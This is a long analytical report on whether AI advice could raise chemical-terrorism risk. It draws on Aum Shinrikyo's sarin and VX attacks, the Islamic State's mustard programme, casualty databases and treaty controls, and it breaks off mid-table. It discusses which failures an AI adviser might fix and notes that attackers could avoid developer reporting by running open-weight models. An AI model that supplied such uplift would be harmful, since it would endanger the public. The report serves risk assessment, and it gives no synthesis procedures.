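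Attackers have killed far fewer people than chemical weapons physically could, partly because many never wanted mass death. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, reviewed earlier poisonings and found that most had a narrow purpose, such as killing a particular person or damaging a country's exports. He thought this might partly explain why no mass destruction followed. He contrasted these cases with the use of warfare agents, which armies had developed for their own needs and terrorists would have great trouble making and using. When he wrote, Aum Shinrikyo was the only organisation known to have tried to use such agents on a large scale.

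Other groups considered chemicals and chose something else. Besides the appeal of guns and explosives, the National Academies list the fear of self-poisoning, the time a chemical weapon takes to develop, and the risk of losing supporters as deterrents. Binder knows of 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in at least 12 of these cases they went on to plan a conventional attack. AI advice would not affect some of these deterrents, but it might weaken others, especially where people gave up because the work was too hard.

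The central question for AI is how much skill matters, and the evidence conflicts. According to the National Academies, better-educated perpetrators were more likely to succeed in using a chemical or biological agent, and those with a college education caused far more injuries. If education helped by providing knowledge, an AI model could provide some of that knowledge to people who lack it. But educated people may also have more money, better access to materials or more patience.

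In Binder's data on individuals, by contrast, twelve people carried out plots that each killed five or more victims. They killed 203 people in all, or about 17 each. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. They did this without anything like the expertise that worries AI developers.

Both findings can be true. Killing a dozen or so people with poison evidently takes little knowledge of chemistry, and AI can add little to a skill that uneducated murderers already have. Expertise probably matters more for an attack that would kill hundreds. The record contains almost no successful attacks on that scale to learn from, and an AI adviser would help most with those.

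Advice would still not supply everything that made the worst cases so deadly. Iraq and Syria had factories, military delivery systems, poorly protected civilian targets and no police force to fear. The Bhopal plant had a large stock of a toxic chemical beside crowded housing. Insurgents come closest to a state's position, since they may hold territory and have money and time. Binder finds that at least 43% of the recorded attacks took place during an active insurgency, and that insurgents' use of chemicals has become more sophisticated over the past forty years. Their tolls have stayed far below those of states, even when they were as well resourced as the Islamic State.

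### Gaps in the record

No non-state chemical attack killed a thousand people between 1990 and 2024. Under a standard statistical rule, if an event has not happened in a given number of years, its true annual rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number, at the 95% confidence level. For these 35 years, the upper bound is 0.086 attacks a year, or about one every twelve years. The true rate is probably much lower, but the absence of such attacks cannot establish this by itself. The calculation also assumes that future attackers will resemble past ones, and AI uplift puts that assumption in doubt.

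START works only from public sources, so it misses plots that intelligence services kept quiet and poisonings that doctors mistook for illness. It may also miss plots in countries more secretive than the United States, which accounts for about a fifth of all events and an even larger share of known individual perpetrators. Binder attributes the larger share of perpetrators mainly to the country's relatively open courts. He also suspects that some people who carried out successful conventional attacks had first explored chemical weapons without anyone finding out.

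States can hide far more. Flatoff reports that in 2026 international inspectors found a large undeclared cache of chemical weapons in Syria, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Inspectors had questioned Syria's declaration for a decade, but the cache came to light only after the Assad government fell. Casualty figures reflect only the weapons that governments chose to use, so they leave out hidden stockpiles like this one.

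The data are also too old to test the effect of AI help. Castro-Delgado and colleagues' data end in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and the University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* lists its last update as December 31, 2024. Models have improved a lot since then. Even a complete record up to the present might not reveal an effect, because serious chemical plots are rare and can take years to develop.

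Well-resourced groups that set out to make warfare agents are rarer still. Leitenberg, who judged the threat very low in 2018, knew of only two that had succeeded: Aum Shinrikyo with sarin in the early 1990s and the Islamic State with sulfur mustard in 2015. Any estimate of what such a group could do with better advice must rely heavily on those two cases, and Aum's is much better documented.

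## What Aum Shinrikyo attempted and what it achieved

Aum Shinrikyo began in 1984 as a yoga school in Tokyo. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partially sighted acupuncturist who later took the name Shoko Asahara. In 1995 his followers released sarin on the Tokyo subway. By then the group had spent about five years trying to make biological and chemical weapons, and much of what outsiders know about those efforts comes from the people who ran them.

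Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, began interviewing imprisoned Aum members in 2008. His team published its study in 2011 and a corrected edition a year later, *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), whose title is the group's name in Japanese. The team held 25 interviews, 20 of them with two men on death row: Masami Tsuchiya, the group's leading chemist, and Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, who helped with the chemical work. Both also answered questions by letter.

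The prison limited each interview to an hour and allowed no recordings. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to take part, so the account of that programme depends on what his colleagues remembered or guessed. The prisoners had an obvious reason to say they had only followed orders, but Danzig and colleagues found many of them candid, because their trials were long over and they often accepted blame.

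The 2011 study of Aum reported that the cult's sarin factory had produced a small amount of sarin, but was revised after further interviews to conclude that the factory had never produced any. Nobody can question the main witnesses further, because Japan hanged Asahara, Endo, Nakagawa and Tsuchiya in July 2018.

### Members, money and legal protection

Aum had about 1,300 members in July 1987 and 4,000 by the end of 1989. By 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in Russia, Germany and the United States. Teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh puts its peak worldwide membership at 20,000 to 40,000 and its fortune at about $1.5 billion. Staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (1995), in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, put its assets at $1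 billion.

Nobody has published accounts that would settle the figure, but a lack of money was clearly not what held the weapons programmes back. Members who became monks or nuns gave the group everything they owned, cut ties with their families and worked for Aum full time. There were 390 of them by the end of 1989.

Several leaders had studied science or engineering at good universities. Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Endo had been a graduate student in virology. Hideo Murai, who supervised much of the weapons work, had studied astrophysics and worked in research at a steel company. None of them had made weapons before.

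In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognised Aum as a religious corporation, which brought tax advantages and legal protection against state interference. Officials had first refused because parents complained that the group was taking in their underage children. They gave way after Aum's members protested repeatedly and threatened to sue. Zanders thinks the tax exemption helped the group build its wealth, and that Japan's experience of religious persecution before 1945 made the authorities reluctant to interfere.

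The group had already killed by the time it won recognition. A member drowned by accident during a religious exercise in 1988, and the leaders secretly burned the body to avoid bad publicity. A few months later they strangled a friend of his who wanted to leave the group. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Asahara taught that killing a person could save their soul from accumulating more bad karma.

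Asahara's prophecies changed over the same years. At first he promised to prevent a worldwide catastrophe, then he said that only Aum's members would survive it, and finally he decided to hasten it. An election in February 1990 seems to have led him to that decision. Aum put up 25 candidates and spent about $7 million, but Asahara received only 1,783 votes. Afterwards he concluded that ordinary people were not worth saving.

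Danzig and colleagues found that Aum's leaders chose their weapons out of fascination rather than according to a plan. The leaders were devoted to science fiction and discussed plasma guns and giant mirrors in space. Nakagawa said that everything depended on Asahara's mood. Many of the attacks had narrow purposes, such as getting rid of a hostile lawyer or the head of a rival religion.

### From bacteria to nerve agents

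The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* dates the group's first weapons laboratories to March and April 1990. Endo's team tried to produce botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and made hundreds of tonnes of liquid that was mostly the broth meant for growing the bacteria. Members released it 20 to 40 times that spring and summer, at targets including two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

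Nakagawa said one could count these releases as 20 to 40 attacks, as a single campaign, or as no attack, since the product was not really a toxin. Any database that shows a surge of Aum attacks in the early 1990s reflects a choice among these counts.

Murai also started work on a chemical weapons facility in the summer of 1990, on land the group had just bought in the village of Namino. In October police arrested three leaders for irregularities in the purchase. Aum expected a search and removed every trace of both programmes, and the police did not know they had interrupted work on weapons.

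Endo resumed work in 1992 with the bacterium that causes anthrax, and the group released it in Tokyo in the summer of 1993. This failed too, because the bacteria belonged to a harmless strain used in vaccines. Some of Endo's colleagues knew this but believed he had found a way to make the strain dangerous. Later genetic analysis of a surviving sample showed that he had not. Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

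Tsuchiya had meanwhile made a first small sample of sarin in July 1993, within weeks of receiving the task. He told the interviewers that Murai had described the project as defensive, meant to help the group recognise the gas if an enemy used it. Murai then asked for about 70 tonnes.

Danzig and colleagues think Aum's chemical programme worked and its biological one failed partly because a trained chemist can learn much of what is needed from published work, whereas growing dangerous bacteria takes more practical experience. A chemist can also check quickly what he has made, while Aum never really knew what its biological products could do. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* similarly concludes that deadly bioterrorism may be much harder than people often suppose. However, the comparison rests largely on two men. Tsuchiya was a capable chemist working in his own field, while Endo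 had trained with viruses and was trying to grow bacteria.

The table follows the chronology that Nakagawa drew up for the Danzig team. Where courts established the outcome of an attack, it follows *Other Violent Incidents*, a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice.

| Date | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March–July 1990 | Releases of supposed botulinum toxin | No known casualties |
| October 1990 | Police arrest three leaders over a land purchase | Aum dismantles its weapons facilities |
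| June–August 1993 | Releases of anthrax bacteria in Tokyo | No known human casualties |
| July 1993 | Tsuchiya makes sarin for the first time | |
| September 1993 | Aum declares its sarin factory complete | The factory never produces sarin |
| November and December 1993 | Two sarin attacks on Daisaku Ikeda, leader of a rival religious movement | Ikeda is unhurt, but one attacker is severely poisoned |
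| May 9, 1994 | Sarin attack on the lawyer Taro Takimoto | He is poisoned but survives |
| June 27, 1994 | Sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto | Eight people die |
| September 1994 | VX attack on Takimoto, and an attack with phosgene, a choking agent, on the journalist Shoko Egawa | Both survive |
| December 2, 1994 | VX attack on Noboru Mizuno, who had sheltered former members | He is poisoned but survives |
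| December 12, 1994 | VX attack on Tadahito Hamaguchi, whom Asahara took for a spy | He dies |
| January 4, 1995 | VX attack on Hiroyuki Nagaoka, head of an association of Aum's victims | He is poisoned but survives |
| Late January 1995 | VX attack on Ryuho Okawa, leader of another religious movement | No known injury |
| March 15, 1995 | Release of supposed botulinum toxin at a Tokyo subway station | No known casualties |
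| March 20, 1995 | Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway | 14 people die, one of them in 2020 |
| March 22, 1995 | Police begin raiding Aum's properties | |
| May 16, 1995 | Police arrest Asahara | |

Sources disagree on some entries. Zanders, for instance, dates the failed sarin attack on Ikeda to March 1994. Bleek writes that the group's assassination attempts with chemicals never succeeded, but a court convicted Asahara of Hamaguchi's murder, among others. Nakagawa counted twelve chemical attacks, including the cyanide attempts that followed the subway attack. Three of the twelve killed someone.

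### How many people the attacks killed and injured

In Matsumoto, Aum targeted three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute that it expected to lose. Late on the evening of June 27, 1994, members released sarin near the building where the judges lived, and the wind carried much of it into neighbouring homes. All three judges fell ill but survived. The ruling was postponed, as Aum had wanted. Tsuchiya later told police that the attack was also a test.

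Older accounts, including those of Zanders and the Senate staff, give seven deaths in Matsumoto. The eighth victim, Sumiko Kono, died in 2008 after fourteen years in a coma. Estimates of the number injured vary more. The Justice Ministry gives about 140, based on criminal trial records, Danzig and colleagues give 200, and Zanders gives 600. The Senate staff statement gives both "over 200" and "over 500". A criminal court needs proof that the gas injured a particular person, while the higher figures presumably include anyone who sought medical attention.

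Five Aum members released sarin on trains on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush hour of March 20, 1995. The trains were converging on Kasumigaseki, the district where the police and several ministries have their headquarters. Prosecutors at first counted 11 dead. The Senate staff counted 12 by October 1995, and the usual figure later became 13. The toll is now 14, because Sachiko Asakawa, who was severely disabled by the attack, died of its effects in 2020.

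Prosecutors first counted 3,796 injured in Tokyo and later 6,252. The Justice Ministry's figure of more than 5,800 is the number of people who received payments under a law to compensate Aum's victims. Danzig and colleagues caution that "injured" here mainly means people who applied for compensation, and estimate that only a few hundred had serious physical injuries. The lowest published figures, of about a thousand, leave out the many people who went to hospital but showed no clear signs of poisoning. Some had breathed a little sarin, and others were frightened or wanted to be checked as a precaution.

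The larger figures are still meaningful, since thousands of people needed attention that day. Some victims did not fully recover, and researchers found problems with memory and coordination in victims more than seven years later.

Aum's nerve agents killed 23 people: eight in Matsumoto, 14 in Tokyo, and Hamaguchi. In the other cases for which the court convicted Asahara, his followers strangled or suffocated six people, and a seventh died from an anaesthetic overdose during a kidnapping.

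Aum members still at large tried to release cyanide gas in Tokyo stations between April and July 1995. They injured at most four people and killed nobody.

Danzig and colleagues claim that purer sarin or a more effective release would have killed more people in the subway attack, which seems almost certain. Chemical weapons experts went further, telling the Senate staff that better sarin and a better means of spreading it could easily have killed tens of thousands. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) repeats that figure for Japan as a whole, and suggests that the group needed perhaps only a little more time or luck. A toll that high is hard to believe, because by the usual estimate even the Syrian army's attack on Ghouta killed about 1,400 people. A crowded subway is an enclosed space, so the two attacks aren't directly comparable, but nobody has shown how Aum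 would have killed ten times as many people as died in Ghouta.

### Seventy tonnes on paper

Aum's factory, Satyam 7, stood in the village of Kamikuishiki near Mount Fuji. Aum planned to produce 70 tonnes of sarin there, and Asahara ordered production of two tonnes a day. About 100 members worked on the factory, and a UN estimate put the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million. The factory completed only the earlier part of the production process before Aum shut it down in December 1994.

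All the sarin Aum used came from laboratories. From Tsuchiya's recollections, the total seems to have been some tens of kilograms, less than a thousandth of the planned amount. The Justice Ministry describes the factory as nearly complete and says Aum ran it in order to produce sarin. This account is compatible with the Danzig team's finding, since the court convicted Asahara of preparing for murder and did not need to show that the factory had succeeded.

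Nakagawa believed that Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years. His view deserves to be taken seriously because he knew the programme from the inside, but it is a guess. The group would have had to solve problems it had been stuck on for more than a year, in a large building that leaked and that neighbours were already complaining about.

Most of what went wrong came from inexperience and poor organisation. The factory's managers had no experience of industrial chemistry and, in Nakagawa's view, simply tried to do on a large scale what Tsuchiya had done in a laboratory. Zanders adds that Aum relied on relatively unskilled members to run its installations. The group also had little division of labour, so the people who developed an agent often had to work out how to spread it and then carry out the attack, with no training in planning an operation. The lack of skills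 was even worse in the biological programme.

Aum's biological programme failed because it never obtained bacteria that could hurt anyone, or never kept them harmful. The chemists had much less trouble getting materials because they could buy what they needed on the open market. But by the time Aum decided to attack the subway, it had destroyed most of its stocks, and Tsuchiya had to improvise with what was left. The sarin used in Tokyo was about half as pure as the sarin used in Matsumoto.

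Accidents happened throughout the program. During the second attack on Ikeda, the attackers' vehicle caught fire and the driver nearly died of sarin poisoning. Murai had ignored a subordinate's warning that this would happen. The factory leaked at least twice in 1994. Danzig and colleagues found no sign that these accidents deterred anyone.

Rank in Aum depended on devotion to Asahara, and this distorted technical decisions. Tsuchiya was the best chemist but stood low in the hierarchy. By his own account, which flatters him, he objected in 1994 to a production method he thought inferior, and Murai rebuked him. Endo kept his programme through three years of complete failure, apparently because he was senior and good at raising money. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary on the website of CNAS, the think tank that published the Danzig study, reports that leaders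 also exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara.

Secrecy made these problems harder to correct. Roughly a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks and did most of the important work, and they could not advertise for a specialist or ask an outsider what they were doing wrong. Partly to avoid attention, Aum often built its own equipment when it could have bought something better, and much of what it built broke down. But the group kept its secret for years, so from its point of view the trade-off was not foolish.

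Finally, Aum was nearly always in a hurry. Members built the factory around the clock, and poor workmanship caused some of the leaks. Asahara demanded attacks before anyone was ready. The group had about two days to prepare the subway attack, though in that case pressure from the police caused the rush.

These weaknesses made one another worse, so we can't tell how much each contributed. An expert adviser, human or AI, could have helped with some of them but not others. Despite these weaknesses, the group improved a great deal. Its first sarin attacks, in late 1993, hurt only the attackers. About seven months later, with a better design, Aum killed people in Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues were struck most by this persistence, and they warn against treating a run of failures as proof that a group is harmless.

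### What neighbours and police knew

By 1989, parents had complained to the police that Aum was abducting and assaulting recruits and their relatives. When the lawyer Sakamoto and his family disappeared that November, their flat contained an Aum badge and his untouched wallet. Police came to question the group 16 days after the family was murdered. By then Asahara had left for Germany with several senior followers, including some of the killers. Police did not solve the case until members confessed after the subway attack.

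During the anthrax releases of 1993, about 100 people in one Tokyo neighbourhood complained of a foul smell from an Aum building. Police took samples there, but according to Bleek nobody tested them until 1995. Bleek worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, so his account is not fully independent of it. Aum moved the work to the countryside.

In September 1993 Asahara and 24 followers flew to Australia, where customs officers found dangerous chemicals in their luggage and a court fined Endo and Nakagawa. The group then spent about a week on a remote sheep station it had acquired, apparently to look for uranium. Australian police later found dead sheep there, along with traces of a chemical that sarin leaves behind, and concluded that Aum had tested the gas. The Strategist reports the test as a fact. Danzig and colleagues are more doubtful, because the traces may have had another source,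 and Nakagawa dismissed the story as a rumour. Whether the test happened matters mainly for judging how much Aum knew about its sarin before the Matsumoto attack.

 

In Matsumoto, police focused on a resident who kept chemicals at home, although those chemicals could not have caused the deaths. The resident, Sumiko Kono's husband, was himself a victim of the attack. The police paid little attention to the fact that the gas had reached three judges in a case against Aum.

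Twelve days later a strong smell spread from Aum's compound in Kamikuishiki and reportedly killed plants nearby. Aum refused to let the police in, and the Senate staff found that the police did not pursue the matter. After another leak in November, police took soil samples outside the factory and found traces that pointed to sarin production. A newspaper reported the finding on January 1, 1995. That month Kyle Olson, an American analyst, judged that terrorists had used Matsumoto as a rehearsal and would strike the Tokyo subway next.

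Even then the police had a legal problem, because no Japanese law prohibited making poison gas. They needed evidence of a particular murder, assault or kidnapping. They got it when members abducted the brother of a woman who had fled the group, and one of the abductors left a fingerprint.

The Danzig study, as quoted by CNAS, calls the policing "remarkably lax". The study attributes this partly to conditions in Japan at the time, when there was little worry about terrorism, religious groups had wide freedom and the police were fragmented. It also warns against hindsight. Aum would have seemed eccentric and harmless to someone who knew only about its search for uranium, but formidable to someone who saw only its chemical programme.

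Police pressure worked surprisingly well when it came. Arrests over a land purchase in 1990 set the chemical programme back about two years. A newspaper report in January 1995 led Aum to spend two months destroying its stocks and hiding its equipment.

The last intervention, a police raid planned for March 22, had a worse result. Aum's leaders learned of the plan by March 18. The Senate staff found that the group had recruited members of Japan's armed forces, partly to gather intelligence on the government. The leaders chose to attack the subway to disrupt the investigation, and Danzig and colleagues think Asahara also wanted a disaster that would confirm his prophecies. Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who studied the group, described the attack to the writer Lawrence Shainberg as improvised. By early September police had raided about 300 locations and arrested 398 members.

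## What the Aum case can show about attackers with AI help

Writers on terrorism draw opposite lessons from Aum Shinrikyo. Some see a group that had money, trained chemists and years of freedom but still killed few people, and conclude that the barriers to chemical terrorism are high. Others see beginners who learned to make nerve agents and came close to doing far more harm, held back by mistakes that another group could avoid. The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether Aum failed because the work is inherently hard or because of problems specific to the group.

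Peter Bergen, an American terrorism analyst, takes the first view in CTC Sentinel (2026). He notes that Aum had scientists and a large fortune but killed few people in a crowded, enclosed subway, and concludes that even well-equipped terrorists could cause panic but not mass destruction. Zanders thought terrorists could certainly acquire chemical or biological weapons, but only after overcoming "enormous obstacles", and he expected their agents to be of much lower quality than an army's. He complained that analysts treated a group's interest in such weapons as if success would follow almost automatically. Chevrier, in *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo*, recalls doubting the first reports from Tokyo because a nerve agent should have killed more people.

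*Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes how the second view came to dominate American policy. Kyle Olson, the analyst who had predicted an attack on the Tokyo subway, told the US Senate that Aum was not very competent. He found this more alarming, because if such a group could make these weapons in secret, others could too. Danzig's team judged the chemical programme more capable than the subway attack suggested, according to the summary reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011). The National Academies call Aum's capability remarkable, because making nerve agents on that scale would ordinarily require state backing.

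Parts of both views can be true, because a group may be able to make a nerve agent and still have more effective ways to kill. Tucker, in *Toxic Terror* (2000), wrote that the attack had shown that chemical weapons were within the technical reach of sophisticated terrorists, and that an ordinary bomb would probably have killed more people.

The first view is also less reassuring about AI than it looks, because the barriers that protect society may not stay high. Bergen expects AI and synthetic biology to lower them, but most of his reasons concern viruses. For chemical weapons, he cites the drug-discovery model that proposed thousands of toxic molecules, and he stresses that nobody has shown they would work as weapons.

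### Which failures came from a lack of knowledge

Suppose Aum could have consulted an AI model that answered every question with a specialist's knowledge. The table gives a rough judgement of how much difference this would have made.

| What went wrong | What Aum mainly lacked | Could advice have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| The biological agents were harmless | Practical skill and dangerous organisms | Partly |
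| The factory never produced sarin | Industrial experience and good workmanship | Partly |
| The sarin used in Tokyo was impure | Time and materials | Hardly |
| Releases harmed fewer people than intended | Knowledge, practice and time to prepare | Partly |
| Accidents poisoned members | Caution, and leaders who listened | Hardly |
| Unsuitable people ran important projects | Sound organisation | Hardly |
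| Fear of the police interrupted the work | Freedom from interference | No |

*AI and Cheap Weapons* attributes Aum's failures, including the poor quality of the sarin used in Tokyo, to a lack of technical expertise. This explanation is reasonable for the biological programme but fits the subway attack badly, because Aum's chemist had made much purer sarin the year before. By March 1995 the group was short of materials and time, and expert advice would not have supplied them.

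Advice might have helped more with the factory, since its managers were new to industrial chemistry. It would have done less about the hurried and careless building work, because an adviser can improve a plan but can't make the people who carry it out more skilful or patient.

Bad organisation is harder still to fix from outside. Aum's leaders already had better advice than they followed, because Murai dismissed his subordinates' objections. A leader who dismisses his own chemist may also dismiss a chatbot, or he may trust it more because it isn't competing for his favour. The Aum case doesn't show which is more likely.

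AI advice could matter most where secrecy had cut Aum off from expertise. Every specialist whom a group recruits or consults might inform on it. An AI model would let a dozen people draw on knowledge from many fields without telling anyone what they were doing. If the model ran on its developer's servers, the developer might notice and report them, but they would avoid that risk by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

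Better advice could also save time. Aum first killed people with sarin almost a year after first making it, following three attacks that killed nobody. A group that needed fewer attempts would give neighbours and police fewer chances to notice it. It would still have to buy materials and find somewhere to work, and either could expose it, as could accidentally poisoning its own members.

### Recipes and practical skill

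Presenting his study in 2011, Danzig explained the difference between Aum's biological and chemical programmes by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained person making chemical agents can "follow the recipe", according to CNAS. Specialists describe this as the difference between tacit and explicit knowledge. *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (Lucey, 2021), a master's thesis comparing Aum with the Islamic State, defines explicit knowledge as information that is easy to find, understand and pass on.

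Biology depends more on tacit knowledge than chemistry does because living things are less predictable. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, which uses Aum as its case study, describes how each step in making a biological agent involves dozens of small judgements that people learn by repetition. Someone in an improvised laboratory may take weeks to find out why a culture has failed, or may never find out. Bleek likewise thinks Aum's failures show how much specialised tacit knowledge biological weapons require, and he sees chemical weapons as somewhat different.

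The Aum case weakens one of the main reasons for thinking that chemical harm can be contained, the expectation that production will stay hard. People who cite Aum as proof that tacit knowledge protects society are mostly citing its biological programme. In the chemical programme, Masami Tsuchiya made a first sample of sarin within weeks of being asked, although he had never made a weapon before. For someone like him, the barrier was already low in 1993, without any AI. Society was protected because few people with his training wanted to do what he did.

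Danzig's point applies only to people with suitable training, though. A chemistry degree includes years of supervised laboratory work, which gives chemists tacit knowledge that an untrained person would lack even with the clearest written procedure.

Recruiting a chemist does not guarantee success. From late 2003, an insurgent group in Iraq known as the al-Abud network recruited two chemists, one after the other, bought them materials and asked for a nerve agent and sulfur mustard. Leitenberg reports that neither man produced either agent, and calls both incompetent. American investigators had broken up the network by June 2004.

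Some analysts doubt that tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier in any field. They argue that much of it is ordinary information that nobody has written down, and that an AI model could break it into steps and explain each one. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, had no training in chemistry but built a large bomb with information he found online. Making explosives differs from making a nerve agent, so his case shows only that determined amateurs can sometimes do difficult chemistry from written sources. Aum's history can't show how much laboratory training an AI model can replace, so that question has to be tested by experiment.

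Aum's history suggests that small-scale and large-scale production are separate problems. The group made enough sarin in laboratories to kill people in two cities, but it never produced any in its factory, despite spending millions of dollars. The premise that production stays hard is therefore weak for attacks that might kill dozens of people, and considerably stronger for attacks that would need tonnes of agent.

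### The Islamic State had territory and staff

The Islamic State had advantages that Aum lacked. At its height it governed more people than live in New York City, by Bergen's account, and could tax them at will. Columb Strack, a Middle East analyst, writes in the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* that jihadist groups in Iraq had experimented with chemicals for years without much success. The capture of Mosul in 2014 gave the Islamic State laboratories, industrial chemicals and a large city where no police force would interrupt the work.

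It began with captured industrial chemicals, mainly chlorine, and was using sulfur mustard by the summer of 2015. It is not known to have made a nerve agent. Strack points out that low-grade mustard takes little expertise and that the knowledge is widely available. The programme is therefore weak evidence about whether its staff could have managed anything harder.

Accounts of that staff differ. Strack describes a team of foreigners and Iraqis, some of whom had reportedly worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical programme, though probably in junior posts. Leitenberg thinks a single French national did the essential work. WaterISAC's *How the Islamic State Developed Chemical Weapons* (2019) summarises an interview with an Iraqi scientist whom the group forced to take part. If Leitenberg is right, the group depended on one competent person, and an AI model able to do that person's work would be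 valuable to a similar group.

The Islamic State's chemical weapons did little damage, although the casualty counts are poor. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Islamic State Chemical Weapons*, Markus Binder and two colleagues at START report possibly 37 attacks and a handful of confirmed deaths. They found evidence for one death and 39 injuries from sulfur mustard. The death followed an attack on the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. OPCW investigators later blamed the Islamic State for a separate mustard attack on the town on September 1 and identified 11 people with symptoms of exposure, according to the Arms Control Association's *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria*. WaterISAC counts hundreds of casualties across the whole programme, but that figure includes chlorine attacks, for which the evidence is weaker.

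As Iraqi forces prepared to retake Mosul, the head of US Central Command said that ISIS's chemical weapons had not been militarily significant, according to Military Times' *The ISIS chemical weapons arsenal is weak*. Binder's team saw no sign that ISIS's crude delivery methods improved. Aum's delivery methods did improve, even though it had far fewer people and no territory.

Lack of interest may explain some of this. Binder's team looked through more than 80 issues of Islamic State magazines and newsletters and found no mention of chemical weapons, even in issues published within about a week of an attack. These publications celebrated minor skirmishes and advertised the group's drones. The researchers suspect the leadership never fully supported the chemical programme. Strack adds that armed drones frightened enemy troops just as well and were cheaper and easier to use.

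Holding a city kept the police away, but it also made the programme a target for an enemy with aircraft and informants. In February 2016 American special forces captured one of the programme's leading figures, who revealed names and locations during about a month of questioning, and airstrikes followed. The group's chemical attacks stopped after it lost Mosul in the summer of 2017, and Strack found no more recorded by October.

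Aum had a capable chemist but ran its projects badly, while the Islamic State had space, money and materials but mediocre expertise. In principle, an expert adviser would have helped the Islamic State more, because it already had much of what advice cannot supply. AI help may therefore matter most for insurgents who hold territory, and less for isolated individuals who would still lack those other resources.

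Lucey concludes that a safe haven and the ability to change technical approach make a chemical weapons effort more likely. Advice could help a group change approach, as Aum did when it turned from bacteria to nerve agents, but could not give it a safe haven. The conclusion is plausible, but both groups he compares succeeded in making an agent. Comparing them with groups that tried and failed, such as the al-Abud network, would better test which conditions matter.

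In 2017 an Islamic State controller in Syria coached two brothers in Sydney over the internet to build a device that would release a toxic gas, much as people worry an AI model could coach novices. The brothers had obtained some of the chemicals, but Australian police arrested them and said they were a long way from a working device. Binder's team thinks the controller may have improvised the plan after an attempt to bomb an airliner failed, so the plot may be weak evidence of the group's wider ambitions. This plot and the German ricin case of 2018 show that distant experts were coaching novices before capable chatbots existed. In both cases the coaching got the plotters started, and the police stopped them before they could attack. However, an AI model could advise thousands of people at a time, while a human controller can advise only a few.

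### How far one case can be stretched

Japan's laws were weaker when Aum was making chemical weapons. In the spring of 1995 parliament made it a crime to produce, possess or release sarin and similar substances. It also passed a law that banned chemical weapons and regulated the chemicals used to make them, which allowed Japan to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention that September. In October a court ordered Aum's religious corporation dissolved, and in December parliament gave officials more power to supervise religious groups. A 1999 law allowed the authorities to monitor groups that had committed indiscriminate mass murder and to inspect their premises. Aum's successor groups are still under surveillance.

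These changes matter because Aum benefited greatly from its freedom to operate. In late 1994 police had soil samples that pointed to sarin production, but making sarin was not a crime. Today the same samples would be evidence of a serious offence. The Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to criminalize such work, so a group that copied Aum in a well-policed country would probably be stopped sooner. The laws did not restrain the Islamic State in Mosul, where no government could enforce them.

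Judging the present by Aum's record would therefore lead us to overestimate how long a group could work undisturbed in a country like Japan, and to underestimate how much expert help it could get without recruiting anyone. We can't tell from the record alone which change is larger. The answer probably varies from place to place, because AI models are available almost everywhere, including where there are no competent police.

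The known cases are also an unusual sample. The public hears about groups that attack and some of those that police catch, but groups that try for a few months and give up in secret leave no record. The known cases therefore probably make success look more common than it is among all groups that try. On the other hand, Bleek blames Aum's biological failures as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the work, and warns that a future group may be less inept. He also advises caution about drawing general lessons from a group as strange as Aum.

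In July 1995, months after the Tokyo attack, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, Philip Wilcox, said that a barrier had fallen and that such attacks were likely to happen again and again. Some specialists disagreed, including the political scientist David Rapoport, and thought the new focus on unconventional weapons was mistaken and wasteful. Reader describes them as a marginalised minority in the late 1990s, when the US government was spending heavily to prepare for chemical and biological terrorism. Strategists have since argued about whether the focus on Aum left the country less ready for 2001, when al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners.

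Terrorists quickly copied earlier innovations, such as aircraft hijacking, but no other group has carried out a comparable nerve agent attack on a city in the more than thirty years since Aum's. This is better evidence than Aum's own failures that few groups are both willing and able to carry out such an attack. But groups have been able to ask a capable AI model for help only in the last few of those years.

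## How well treaties and chemical controls monitor precursors

A group trying to repeat Aum Shinrikyo's purchases of chemicals would face more obstacles today, when 193 states belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. National authorities and chemical companies create most of those obstacles, while international inspectors deal mainly with governments and industrial plants.

### What the Convention bans and what inspectors check

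The Convention bans any chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it names that chemical, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a primer for student debates, explains. For example, a waterworks may store chlorine, but a militia that fills bombs with it has chemical weapons. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, and it extends the ban to newly invented poisons intended as weapons.

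Inspectors can't see intentions, so the Convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules and requires routine checks on them. The criteria in the table come from the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East.

| Schedule | Link to weapons | Peaceful uses | What it mainly contains |
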